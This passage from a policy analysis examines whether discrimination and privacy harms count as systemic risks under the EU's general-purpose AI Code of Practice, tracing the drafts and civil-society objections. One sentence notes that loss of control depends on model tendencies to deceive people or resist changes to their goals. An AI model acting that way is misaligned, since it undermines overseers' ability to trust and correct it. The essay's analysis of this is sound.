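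The fullest reply to the drafters is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group. CDT objects to any test that requires "a cause-and-effect relationship" between high-impact capabilities and a risk, because this adds a second condition after the model itself has qualified. That condition is in Article 3(65), however, so this is really a complaint about the Act. CDT is more persuasive on how strictly to apply the condition. It points out that the Act describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach (Recital 110). This description fits badly with the idea that only frontier models pose such risks, because if a risk increases with capability, weaker models can usually pose it too, to a smaller extent.

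Recital 110 also lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that deserve attention, although weaker models were already known to be biased when the legislators wrote it. This suggests that a risk can qualify as systemic even if weaker models also pose it. But the recital is weaker evidence than it looks, because according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators took it "intentionally and almost entirely" from the G7 code of conduct, and they may never have checked each item against their own definition.

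CDT also cites Article 41 as a sign of the legislators' intentions, because it lets the Commission set its own specifications if a harmonised standard does not adequately address fundamental rights. CDT finds it "perplexing" that neglect of rights could count against a standard but not against the Code. Article 41 is good evidence that the legislators cared about rights in the rules for models, but it does not indicate which harms to rights are systemic.

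The drafters did not consistently apply the strict reading to their own mandatory list. Weaker models can write phishing emails, and some can help with simple hacking, so the drafters limited the listed risk to a more serious form, "large-scale sophisticated" cyberattacks. Their test for harmful manipulation was much looser. It treated the risk as present unless a provider could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that a product built on its model could use the manipulative or deceptive techniques that the Act bans. Providers of many models well behind the frontier probably could not rule this out. If the drafters could still list manipulation, they could also have defined a serious form of discrimination and listed it.

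The strict reading also leads to an absurd result for the dangers that worried the drafters most, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. Suppose that only one model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that three years later hundreds of ordinary models can. The danger has grown, but on the strict reading it would no longer be a systemic risk, because it is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

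The final Code comes closer to the moderate reading. The European Commission's published text keeps the three statutory conditions as "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk and adds "contributing characteristics" that help a provider decide whether a risk is systemic. One of these is that the risk "increases with model capabilities or may emerge at the frontier". A risk that exists in weaker models and becomes more serious in stronger ones fits this description. The Code does not explain how the contributing characteristics affect the essential condition of specificity, so a provider could still insist on the strict reading.

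Another, more technical objection is that bias is a propensity, something a model tends to do, rather than a capability, something it can do. The third draft and the final Code both list "discriminatory bias" under "propensities", as a possible source of systemic risk. But loss of control also depends on propensities, such as a tendency to deceive people or to resist changes to the model's goals. Those tendencies become dangerous when a model is capable enough to act on them, and a tendency to discriminate may work in the same way once employers trust a model to select staff.

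Lawyers have not agreed on an answer. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* presents a paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who warns that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" may cause confusion about where a systemic risk comes from. In April 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* introduced the first scholarly commentary on the rules for general-purpose models. The commentary began with Chapter V, which contains Articles 51 and 55. Christoph Winter, its general editor, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", and contributors set out the strongest arguments for each.

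The moderate reading seems best. Unlike the eight negotiators' reading, it gives the words "specific to" some effect, and it agrees better than the strict reading with Recital 110 and the mandatory list. Under the moderate reading, the premise about weaker models does not establish the drafters' conclusion even if it is true, so the dispute becomes largely about evidence.

### Whether reach is enough

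CDT argues that the most capable models multiply existing harms because so many products depend on these models. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar argument in response to the third draft, using a comparison to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine, Marcus said, and do not certify every vehicle that contains it. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that risks to rights are specifically linked to how developers train and set up a model.

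These are good reasons to make the provider responsible, since often only the provider can correct the model. But they do not show that the risk comes from advanced capabilities, because a mediocre model with many users would spread its biases just as widely. Article 3(65) treats reach separately from capabilities, as one way a risk can affect the market.

However, a model's reach depends partly on its capability, because companies tend to adopt the models that work best and hand over more decisions as models improve. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 applicants from a minority. If a more capable successor has the same bias but employers use it for ten times as many applications, it wrongly rejects ten times as many people from that minority. A provider could reasonably treat this as a risk that stems from the model's capabilities on the moderate reading, but not on the strict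 reading, because the bias itself has not changed.

In a submission on the first draft, CDT (2024) complained that the drafters paid too little attention to "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" and too much to theoretical dangers. But evidence of current harm can be used against the rights groups, because a well-documented harm has usually occurred with many ordinary models already. The better the evidence that AI discriminates, the easier it is to argue that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models.

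### Whether bias grows as models improve

CDT also argues that some biases become worse as models grow, and cites research on dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models respond to African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and to standard American English. One part of the test paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with standard versions that had the same meaning. The researchers inserted each text into a prompt about the kind of person who would say it, without mentioning race, and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

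When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When they gave it only text in the dialect, its strongest associations included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also tended to match speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist.

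The researchers then invented criminal trials in which the defendant's words were the only evidence. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used the dialect and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. In another experiment, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death. They favoured death in 27.7% of cases for speakers of the dialect and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

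Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice against African Americans, but they showed more covert prejudice against speakers of the dialect. In the death-sentence experiment, the larger versions of the T5 model followed the general pattern, but the "base" version did not.

Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards better answers, did not solve the problem. Between GPT-3, which had no such training, and GPT-3.5, which did, the average favourability of the open associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The covert associations moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant.

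These results support CDT's point that a bias can grow while a model improves in other ways. One possible reason is that a model has to recognise a dialect before it can treat the speaker differently, although the researchers did not show that better recognition caused the prejudice. They warn that developers who test only for open prejudice may believe they have solved a problem that is getting worse.

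But the same results also confirm the drafters' premise about weaker models. GPT-2, which was tiny by later standards, already associated the dialect with "dirty", "stupid" and "lazy". Open prejudice fell as models grew, so on this evidence some forms of discrimination are more typical of weaker models. The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and far more capable models have appeared since. It also measured size, which is only a rough guide to capability, and concerned an American dialect rather than any European language. The study alone cannot support CDT's broad statement that risks to rights "do emerge from high-impact capabilities", but it is enough to refute any assumption that bias disappears as models improve.

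### Whether privacy harms grow as models improve

There are at least two kinds of privacy harm, and they probably relate to capability in different ways. A model can reproduce personal details from its training text, or it can infer something about a person that no text states.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe the reproduction of training data as a significant privacy problem, because text collected from the web contains a lot of personal data and people can extract some of it from the finished model. They add that models have made false and defamatory claims about real people. These examples show that the harm exists, but not whether it differs between weaker and stronger models. A more capable model might retain more personal details, or its provider might have trained it better to withhold them. A provider would have to measure this in its own models before claiming that the risk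 is, or is not, specific to high-impact capabilities.

Inferring private facts depends more clearly on a model's capability. Other things being equal, a model that understands context better should be better at noticing that a set of messages points to an illness or a pregnancy. Training the model to refuse requests for such inferences could reduce the harm, but the model would still be able to make them. Providers face much the same situation with biological weapons, where they try to stop users from exploiting knowledge that the model still has.

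In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other rights groups also argued that the third draft departed from an international scientific report on AI safety, which accepts that general-purpose AI poses risks to fundamental rights. Yoshua Bengio edited that report and was also one of the Code's chairs, but the two documents do not contradict each other. A scientific report can describe every serious risk of general-purpose AI, while the drafters had to decide which risks met a particular legal definition.

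### Four hard cases

Whether a discrimination or privacy harm is specific to the most capable models depends largely on the kind of harm, as four examples show. The test is the three conditions in Article 3(65). Where the answer is unclear, the final Code's contributing characteristics help.

**Sexual deepfakes.** Fake sexual images of real people cause severe harm that is very hard to reverse, and a few users can produce many of them. These features count towards systemic risk under the contributing characteristics. Specificity is harder to show, because image models far behind the frontier can produce convincing fakes. The risk depends heavily on the training data and the provider's safeguards. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a well-known dataset, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that they could do so only because the dataset was open to outsiders. Often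 only the provider can check a closed dataset. That is a strong argument for requiring providers to clean their data, but it applies to small models as much as to large ones. On specificity alone, sexual deepfakes are the weakest of the four cases, and the legislators' 2026 ban on systems that produce them deals with the problem more directly because it does not depend on capability.

Spread is easy to show for biased hiring advice. The market condition is also easier to meet than for most harms to rights, because recruitment is an economic activity and the free movement of workers is part of the internal market. On the strict reading, the risk is still not systemic, because weaker models give biased advice too. On the moderate reading, it could be systemic in two situations. The provider might find that covert bias increases from one model to the next, as it did in the dialect study. Or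 the model might be so capable that employers let it find, screen and interview candidates with little supervision, so that even a small bias could affect a very large number of people. A provider that finds neither has a reasonable argument that the risk is not systemic, even if individual hiring decisions are unlawful.

The harm of inferring health or sexuality from text comes directly from a model's ability to do it. Specialists could build software to guess private traits before general-purpose models existed, but they needed suitable data and technical skill. With a capable model, a suspicious employer needs only an employee's messages and a short question. The drafters reasoned similarly about weapons, where the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". The final Code also has an entry, absent from the third draft, for capabilities that could cause "persistent and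 serious infringement of fundamental rights", and the ability to infer private traits is an obvious candidate.

A provider could test specificity by giving the same texts to its older and newer models and comparing how accurately they identify traits that people have tried to conceal. If the newest model is much better, the moderate reading is satisfied. The market condition is less certain and would probably depend on whether employers, insurers or advertisers used the model this way on a large scale. The Act bans software that infers sexual orientation from biometric data, such as photographs of faces, but the ban does not cover ordinary text. Carey warns of this kind of regulatory blind spot, where a systemic risk materialises in a product that escapes meaningful oversight because it belongs to none of the high-risk categories.

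AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps without constant supervision, could be used for mass surveillance. An employer, a private investigator or a government could instruct thousands of agents to read people's messages and posts, compare them with photographs and location data, and keep an up-to-date file on each person. Until recently, surveillance this detailed required human analysts, and their number limited how many people anyone could watch. The agents would need long-term planning, tool use and the ability to combine text with images, all of which the final Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission has confirmed that the risk-management duties for models with systemic risk cover their use as agents, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

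This case could satisfy even the strict reading, at least while only the most advanced models can do the work reliably. The surveillance could also spread quickly, because any company could offer it as a service by building on such a model. The market condition is still hard to meet if the main user is a government, unless serious harm to fundamental rights itself counts as harm to the market, as Hacker and colleagues propose. The argument that weaker models do the same thing cannot explain why surveillance is missing from the mandatory list.

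## How the list of risks changed from draft to draft

Discrimination was on the mandatory list of risks from the first draft of the Code in November 2024 until the third draft removed it in March 2025. Privacy violations and sexual-abuse imagery were never on the list. The third draft also removed harm to democracy, which had been listed as part of manipulation, but the final Code restored it.

The table compares these risks with the catastrophic hazards. "Mandatory" means every signatory had to treat the item as a systemic risk. "Optional" means the item was on the separate list in the second or third draft, where the provider judged whether the risk was systemic. "Example" means the drafters mentioned the item only as another risk a provider might find.

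| Risk | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Final Code, 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Example |
| Privacy violations | Example | Optional | Optional | Example |
| Sexual-abuse imagery | Absent (an open question) | Optional | Optional | Example |
| Harm to democracy | Mandatory, within manipulation | Mandatory, within manipulation | Optional | Mandatory, within manipulation |
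| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Mandatory, within loss of control | Mandatory, within loss of control | Mandatory, within loss of control |

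The catastrophic risks on the list changed little from draft to draft. In December 2024, the drafters moved automated AI research from its own entry into the one for loss of control.

### Six risks in the first draft

The European Commission's press release of 14 November 2024, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, listed a taxonomy of systemic risks among the draft's key features. The taxonomy began with six risks that signatories would "treat" as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination".

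The drafters defined the last of these as "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". They took the words about individuals, communities and societies from Recital 110 of the Act and added "large-scale" and "illegal". The entry on manipulation was much broader than its later versions. It covered disinformation and misinformation that put democratic values and human rights at risk, and its examples ranged from election interference to the "oversimplification of knowledge".

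After listing the six risks, the draft added that signatories "may identify further systemic risks". It suggested large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance, among other things, and also mentioned democratic processes and fundamental rights in general. Signatories could have ignored the suggestion without breaking any commitment.

Sexual-abuse imagery appeared only in a question the drafters put to participants about how the taxonomy should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with intimate images made without the subject's consent. The official feedback form, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), repeated the question and limited answers to 500 characters, or about 80 words, compared with 2,000 characters for questions about transparency and copyright. Participants could also upload longer documents.

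The drafters based the list on the severity and probability of each risk and on the Act's definition of systemic risk, but did not give a separate reason for each of the six choices. They also asked participants what else should decide whether a risk is systemic. Their description of systemic risks was still neutral. A risk could be gradual or sudden, intentional or unintentional, and "low-impact high-probability" or the reverse. Discrimination by a widely used model, which is often gradual and unintentional, easily fitted this description.

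### The objections of December 2024

In its submission on the first draft, CDT Europe objected to both qualifiers in the entry on discrimination. It considered "large-scale" unnecessary, because the Act already assumes that companies will use these models widely, and dangerous, because providers might neglect discrimination against small minorities. A model biased against a group of 50,000 people may never harm enough of them to look like a large-scale problem, even if the harm to each person is severe.

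The point about minorities is fair, but deleting the word would have achieved less than CDT Europe hoped. Providers would still have had to consider how far the harm reached, because Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the market and an ability to spread "at scale".

CDT Europe had a stronger case against the word "illegal". Nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to general-purpose models, so a provider might test only for the few forms of bias that were clearly unlawful. The law's list of protected characteristics is short, and European equality bodies had been exploring additions such as socio-economic status and health. The AI Act itself bans systems that exploit people's social or economic situation. None of the other listed risks depended on whether anybody had broken a law.

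As a replacement, CDT Europe proposed to cover bias in any highly consequential decision. It took this test from the GDPR's rule on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Providers would have assessed how much a decision mattered to the person affected, instead of which statute it violated. The proposal would have covered, for example, a model that marks down loan applicants from poor districts, even where no law protects them as a group.

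CDT Europe also wanted to add sexual-abuse imagery, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance to the list. It pointed out that the DSA already treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk for the platforms where people share such imagery, and argued that the rules for the models that produce it should do the same. On privacy, it cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that language models memorise significantly more of their training data as their capacity increases. This finding is directly relevant to the drafters' later argument about capability, because it suggests that at least one privacy risk grows with a model's capacity.

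CDT Europe's broadest complaint in its submission was about the order of the risks. The draft listed cyber offence and weapons first and discrimination last, although researchers had documented bias in existing models and, in CDT Europe's view, there was little clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of weapons or cyberattacks. "This prioritization is backwards," CDT Europe wrote. It expected providers to concentrate on the risks the Code named, even if the list was officially open-ended. It asked the drafters either to rank the risks from least to most speculative or to state that the order had no significance.

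This argument gives too little weight to severity, which the Act's definition of risk includes alongside probability. Evidence about the models of 2024 was also never a good guide to the far more capable models that followed. But the argument does not depend entirely on the catastrophic risks being remote, because even a provider that took them very seriously would have had good reason to test for biases that researchers had already measured.

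Hugging Face, which runs the leading platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published similar criticism on 12 December 2024 in *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments*, which addressed each of the six risks. The paper argued that weapons were a remote concern, that manipulation depended too much on context to evaluate in the model alone, and that loss of control had no clear definition. It said automated AI research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and could at most contribute to other risks. Hugging Face considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded in specific models of harm, but doubted that a provider could connect even these to measurable features of a model without knowing how people would use it.

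Because of that doubt, Hugging Face's position only partly helps the rights groups. Hugging Face agreed with CDT Europe that the list neglected likely harms, but its remark about discrimination could also support leaving the subject to the companies that build hiring or lending tools.

Hugging Face thought the list's main omission was unintentional harm from hasty, very large-scale commercial use. It compared the danger to the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Its alternative taxonomy had three headings: inappropriate use in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and the scaling up of abuse. Harms to rights appeared under the first two. Several biased uses of one model could together seriously disadvantage the same group, and chatbots could lead users to reveal more about themselves than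 they intended.

Hugging Face also suggested that the drafters chose these risks because several large developers had already published safety policies about the same dangers and would accept a list that matched. It warned that this would disadvantage small developers, which rely on shared and open research to comply. Hugging Face has a commercial interest here, since many small developers use its platform, but the list did resemble the large developers' policies, and the next draft explicitly took existing practice into account.

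### Where the second draft put discrimination

The second draft, dated 19 December 2024, split the taxonomy into two lists. Signatories would always treat the "selected systemic risks" as systemic, and would consider the "additional risks for consideration" when they looked for other systemic risks.

The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among its five selected risks, along with cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale harmful manipulation and "loss of human oversight", a temporary name for loss of control. Discrimination became optional only in March 2025. Published accounts disagree about this. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, incorrectly states that the second draft labelled "large-scale discrimination" as optional. The mistake is easy to make because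 that draft's optional list had an entry for "risks related to fundamental rights" and another that mentioned harm from "model malfunction or bias".

The second draft described discrimination in much more detail than the first. It gave as examples the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from one model into many downstream products. It also excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression or of artistic and scientific freedom. The entry therefore covered a model that rejected applicants of one religion unprompted, but not one that a company had deliberately instructed to do so.

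CDT Europe had asked for almost the opposite of this narrowing. The drafters kept both "large-scale" and "illegal", and moved privacy, surveillance and sexual-abuse imagery only to the optional list. That was still an improvement, because signatories would now "commit to considering" these risks, where the first draft used only "may".

The drafters removed the word "disinformation" from the entry on manipulation, which now focused on election interference and coordinated campaigns. CDT Europe had warned that people disagree about what counts as disinformation, often along political lines, and that providers might suppress legitimate speech. The drafters did not say whether this warning had persuaded them.

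They described their main change as publishing the considerations behind the list. They wanted to state clearly which risks signatories had to start from, while leaving "significant flexibility" to identify others. The considerations fell into three groups:

- the Act's own conditions, including that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities;
- the nature of the risk, such as whether harm spreads quickly, cascades, is hard to reverse, or can result from the actions of a few people;
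- practical points, namely whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether a model provider can assess it, and whether anybody has already shown how.

The second group replaced the neutral description in the first draft. A pandemic from an engineered virus fits the description of fast, cascading and irreversible harm started by a few people, but bias that builds up over millions of routine decisions fits it poorly, although one flawed model can affect a great many people. The third group favoured subjects that developers already tested, but discrimination also met that standard, since researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years.

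According to the draft, the drafters used these considerations to choose the five selected risks. They had therefore considered specificity to high-impact capabilities and still put discrimination on the mandatory list in December 2024, and the Act did not change in the following three months.

In a note added to the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists might "ultimately be better placed" in its guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk must apply uniformly to all providers, including those that never sign the Code. The drafters kept the lists in the Code but moved them to an appendix.

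### What the third draft removed

In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, the drafters cut the selected risks to four and moved discrimination to the optional list. The European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), described a "more streamlined structure" and did not mention discrimination.

The drafters gave their two reasons in a box below the list in the text that the European Commission published: whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and whether other laws covered it better. They named the GDPR, the DSA, the Digital Markets Act (which regulates how the largest online platforms compete) and the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems. They did not explain why discrimination, which had apparently been specific enough in December, no longer was.

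The optional list had a new heading, "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". Its entry on fundamental rights gave four examples:

- freedom of expression;
- non-discrimination;
- privacy and the protection of personal data;
- child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

The third draft described rights more fully than any earlier draft but gave them the weakest status. The second draft had committed signatories to considering the additional risks, while the heading in the third described that consideration as only "potential".

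The drafters defended the open-ended list as a way to keep the Code up to date. They did not want to lock in "an inappropriately small set" of systemic risks at a time of high uncertainty. They wrote that many of the optional risks were important and pointed out that a provider would have to document its selection in the Model Report that signatories give the AI Office for each model. But they also described the list as covering risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which was hard to reconcile with a duty to assess every systemic risk.

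Commenters focused on the wording, and CDT called the list "the optional risks list". According to Torchio and Goodger, critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests before human rights. Hugging Face, in *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), found some updates promising but objected that the draft entrenched two of the most problematic categories of risk while weakening transparency, which it thought would hurt smaller developers.

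Few noticed that the third draft also removed democracy from the mandatory list. The first two drafts had described manipulation as a danger to democratic values and to human or fundamental rights. The third defined it as the "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" that leads them to harmful decisions. Its examples were manipulating powerful decision-makers, large-scale fraud, and exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. The mandatory list no longer mentioned elections, and "democratic processes" appeared only on the optional list, under risks to society. A provider could still have treated a campaign to mislead voters as harmful manipulation, but the drafters no longer told it to. They said only that they had "refined and expanded" their descriptions of the risks.

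### What the final Code restored

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025) dropped the heading about "potential consideration". Appendix 1.1 now begins with five types of risk, one for each interest named in Article 3(65). Rights therefore have the same formal status as safety at this level.

A long list of examples follows the five types, and signatories "will draw upon" it when they compile possible systemic risks. It includes non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, as well as two examples that were not in the third draft, public mental health and the concentration of power. The table records these as examples, but they carry more weight than the first draft's examples because signatories have to use them when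 looking for systemic risks, although they don't have to conclude that any of them is one.

Appendix 1.4 contains the mandatory list, now called "specified systemic risks". Its four entries are the same as in the March draft, but in a different order.

Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final Code because they believed it "does not distinguish between systemic risks". The Code does treat the five types of risk alike, but it also specifies four risks that a signatory must identify in every case. A signatory identifies any other risk only through its own analysis. They also ask the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix. The appendix already lists non-discrimination as an example and discriminatory bias as a source of risk, so the addition would matter only if discrimination became a fifth specified risk in Appendix 1.4.

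The entry on manipulation regained most of the content it had lost. It now covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and it ends with a warning that manipulative capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics". This is the only mention of fundamental rights in the mandatory list. The entry protects people when someone uses a model to deceive or pressure them, but not a job applicant whom a biased model rejects, since that involves no manipulation.

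Rights also appear among the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3, the features of a model that may give rise to a systemic risk. Discriminatory bias has been one of these since the first draft, which called it "bias". The concessions were two later additions, an entry for capabilities that seriously infringe fundamental rights and a phrase that gives "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of a model's misalignment with human values, safety researchers' term for behaviour that departs from what people consider right.

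Another change by Samwald and colleagues makes it easier to treat harms to fundamental rights as systemic risks. The third draft listed the number of users among the sources of risk, but its description of systemic risks did not mention how widely people use a model. The final Code adds that a risk is more likely to be systemic if it "increases with model reach", which is often true of discrimination.

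The drafters did not publish an explanation of these changes. The final Code has no boxes comparing it with the previous draft, and the chairs' accompanying statement refers only to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Appendix 1.4 attributes the choice of the four risks to the types, nature and sources of risk and to "international approaches". International approaches cannot explain why discrimination and privacy are missing, since the international list in Recital 110 includes both.

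Neither discrimination nor privacy has a separate entry among the specified risks. The appendix names discrimination twice, once as an example and once as a source of risk, but it names privacy only once, as an example. No listed source mentions a model's ability to infer personal details or its tendency to repeat those in its training data, so a provider would have to consider both under the general entry for capabilities that infringe fundamental rights.

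## How rights groups took part in the drafting and what they obtained

Rights groups had a limited part in making these lists. They attended meetings and sent comments, but 13 independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote every draft and decided which comments to follow.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. They came from model providers, downstream companies, copyright holders' associations, universities and civil society (charities, campaign groups and other non-profits). One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic-risk models, covering how to identify and assess risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how a company should manage them internally.

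The AI Office said participants could comment on each draft in the meetings, or in writing within two weeks. They had two weeks for the first draft and 19 days for the third. For the second, the AI Office set a deadline of 15 January 2025, which gave them almost four weeks, a period that included Christmas. According to the introduction to the third draft, published by the European Commission, there were 427 written submissions to a consultation before the drafting, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. With so many submissions in each round, a group could rarely tell whether its own comments had changed anything.

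Accounts of the meetings differ. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes participants giving verbal feedback, putting questions to the chairs and answering the chairs' questions in polls. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, describes more restricted meetings. Participants had to submit questions in advance on a website where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said there was no chat function and people could react to speakers only with emojis. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply for a speaking slot, though the deadline sometimes passed before they had received the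 document they wanted to speak about.

Model providers were a small minority of the participants, which should have helped the rights groups when questions were voted on. Google complained to the Commission about this imbalance in January 2025. The groups' greater handicap was a lack of staff, as many relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. They also struggled to coordinate. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but never received one, and so copied down names from the screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

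### The experts who wrote the chapter on risk

The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes short biographies of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs. Nine of them led the three groups on systemic risk:

- **Identifying and assessing risks.** Matthias Samwald, the chair, researches AI for science and medicine at the Medical University of Vienna. Marta Ziosi worked on algorithmic bias for a doctorate at Oxford and then on standards for frontier AI. Alexander Zacherl, a systems designer, helped build the research team of Britain's AI Safety Institute.
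- **Reducing risks by technical means.** Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was the chair. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio edited, and Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the British institute.
- **Managing risks inside companies.** Marietje Schaake, the chair, is a technology policy specialist and a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung researches the regulation of advanced AI, and Anka Reuel is a computer scientist who works on technical AI governance.

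Most of the nine drafters had worked on the safety or governance of advanced AI, and none was a human rights lawyer. Only the biography of Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor and vice-chair for copyright, mentions human rights. The drafters' backgrounds do not explain why discrimination was removed from the mandatory list, since the same people had put it there in November 2024. But the rights groups had to argue their case to people who mostly knew the subject from work on safety.

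### The groups that took part

CDT Europe was among the most active rights groups and commented on the drafts in detail. Article 19 and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, also took part. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, belonged to three of the four working groups, all except the one on technical mitigation. In its comments on the third draft, CAIDP called the optional status of rights "UNACCEPTABLE" and asked the drafters to replace wording that only encouraged signatories with "signatories commit to".

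WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, published its objections to the draft on 28 March 2025. It wanted outside experts to assess all general-purpose models by default, and a standard method of risk assessment that did not let each company choose which risks to assess. It also pointed out that the drafters' methods were mostly technical, whereas many harms depend on who uses a model and where. The draft provided for consulting affected people only "where possible and relevant".

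The role of Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), two prominent digital rights organisations, in the drafting is harder to establish. Neither signed the main joint letter of civil society groups, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention them as participants. This does not show that they boycotted the drafting, since CAIDP did not sign the letter either but took part.

### The joint letter of March 2025

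Many of these groups responded jointly to the third draft. In the last week of March 2025, 16 organisations and individuals wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, the campaign network Avaaz, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the European Writers' Council. CDT Europe and 5Rights both published the letter. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* cites the lawmakers' letter of 25 March and agrees with its reading of the Act.

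They listed six consequences of making rights a "potential consideration":

1. Providers would select risks to assess, whereas earlier drafts had expected them to investigate and discover risks.
2. Responsibility would move to downstream companies.
3. Outside assessors would look only at risks that the provider had already identified.
4. Providers could refuse to tell downstream companies about risks they had not selected.
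5. The Code would be a poor model for later technical standards.
6. The EU would depart from the international scientific report on AI safety.

The signatories' points about outside assessors and downstream companies are the most useful, because they show how one decision affects the rest of the Code. If a provider decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, no outside expert has to test the model for it, and a company that builds a hiring tool on the model may learn nothing about the bias. The signatories slightly overstated the effect on downstream companies, since Article 53 of the Act separately requires providers to inform them.

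The letter also answered three arguments for the third draft. The first was that the drafters' approach was easy to comply with because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. The second argument was that harms to rights arise mainly in finished products. The signatories answered that the Act requires model providers to deal with systemic risks whatever duties other companies have, and that providers could identify such harms in practice because MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had already published a list of hazards for general-purpose models. The third was the argument about high-impact capabilities, which the signatories rejected for the same reasons as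 the lawmakers.

Two of the signatories, The Future Society and the think tank Pour Demain, work mainly on the safety of advanced AI. They could sign alongside rights groups partly because the joint letter asked the drafters only to add rights, which a group concerned about loss of control could easily support. The letter did not ask the drafters to remove any catastrophic risk, and it did not repeat CDT Europe's criticism from December 2024 that they were wrong to put weapons and cyberattacks ahead of discrimination.

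On 28 March, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe and colleagues published the opinion piece that accused the drafters of making human rights optional. Her co-authors included David Evan Harris, who had signed the joint letter, and Laura Caroli, who had advised Brando Benifei, the leader of the lawmakers' protest, for ten years. The three texts of that week therefore came from a fairly small and connected circle, so their agreement is less impressive than it may appear.

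The piece also describes a workshop for civil society on 24 March, where one speaker argued that Europe would miss out on innovation unless it asked less of AI companies. The meeting's rules prevented the three from naming the speaker. They took the remark as a sign that economic policy had influenced the draft, as well as the wording of the Act. They also pointed out that the third draft required signatories to define graded levels of risk only for the four mandatory risks, a change that most critics overlooked. A provider that chose to assess discrimination would not have had to decide in advance what level of it was unacceptable.

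### Those who left

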